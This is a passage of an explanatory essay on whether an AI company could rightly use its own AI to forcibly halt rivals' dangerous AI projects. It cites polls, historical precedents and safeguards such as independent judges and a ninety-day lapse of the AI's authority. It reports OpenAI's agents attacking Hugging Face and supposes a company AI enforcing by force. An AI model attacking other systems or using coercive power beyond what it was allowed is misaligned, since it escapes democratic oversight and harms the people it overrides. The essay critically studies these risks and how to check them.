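Polls of Americans offer little support for a company acting alone. In Pew Research Center results published in April 2025, 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Trust in the alternative was similarly low, with 62 per cent having little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

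The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only about 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. A company could claim that most people share its aim of stopping dangerous projects, but these answers don't show whether they would accept a company stopping them by force. Both surveys also took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and covered only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population.

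Some critics distrust AI companies even when the companies warn about AI. In late 2026 Meta's Alexandr Wang warned that people could lose control of AI and said society shouldn't accept a "handover" to it. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate, and thinks democratic government should set the agenda. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence that a new federal agency would enforce.

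### What could lessen the wrong

A company that might one day act could publish its conditions in advance, saying what evidence would persuade it that a project was about to cause a catastrophe, what it would do in response, and what it would leave alone. People could then judge the conditions before the company had anything to gain from bending them, which would partly meet Raz's requirement. But rivals would learn what to hide, and the company could rewrite the conditions, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A plan that depends on surprise can't use this safeguard.

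Outside consent would do more. In the example, requiring three of five independent judges to agree cuts the chance of a harmful act from 41 per cent to about 1 per cent. The judges would have to be people with no shares in any AI company, preferably from several countries, and the company would have to give them its evidence early enough for them to check it. Stardust Solutions, a start-up working on ways to cool the climate, has said it would deploy its technology only at the request of governments. Waiting for such a request is easier for a company with no deadline, but an AI company could choose its judges years ahead so that they could decide in days.

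In 1974 American microbiologists also accepted a temporary halt, agreeing to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together. The halt held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines. But the researchers had chosen to restrain themselves and knew when the halt was due to end, while people whom a company had stopped by force would have only the company's promise that the restriction would end.

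The Roman Republic put a time limit on emergency power. A consul could appoint a dictator for a specific task, and the dictator had to give up the office within six months. Dictators generally complied for about three centuries. In 82 BC, Sulla took the office without a time limit, backed by an army loyal to him. He eventually resigned, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The limit had depended on dictators not having soldiers who would obey them against the state, and a company whose AI obeys only its own executives would have the equivalent of such soldiers.

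The company's promise to give up its power is the hardest to make believable. If it switched off its controls, the danger would return, so it would have to hand enforcement to somebody else. If it promised to do so once a suitable body existed, it could decide for itself when that was. It could instead build the controlling AI to stop enforcing anything after ninety days unless the outside judges renewed its authority, and make it impossible for any executive to retrain the AI without them. That might let a dangerous project restart if the judges deadlocked, a risk that comes with being able to remove the company.

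Such a mechanism would also need testing before anyone relied on it. The company could put one of its current models under the judges' control for ninety days, while customers depended on it, and see whether the model stopped when the judges declined to renew.
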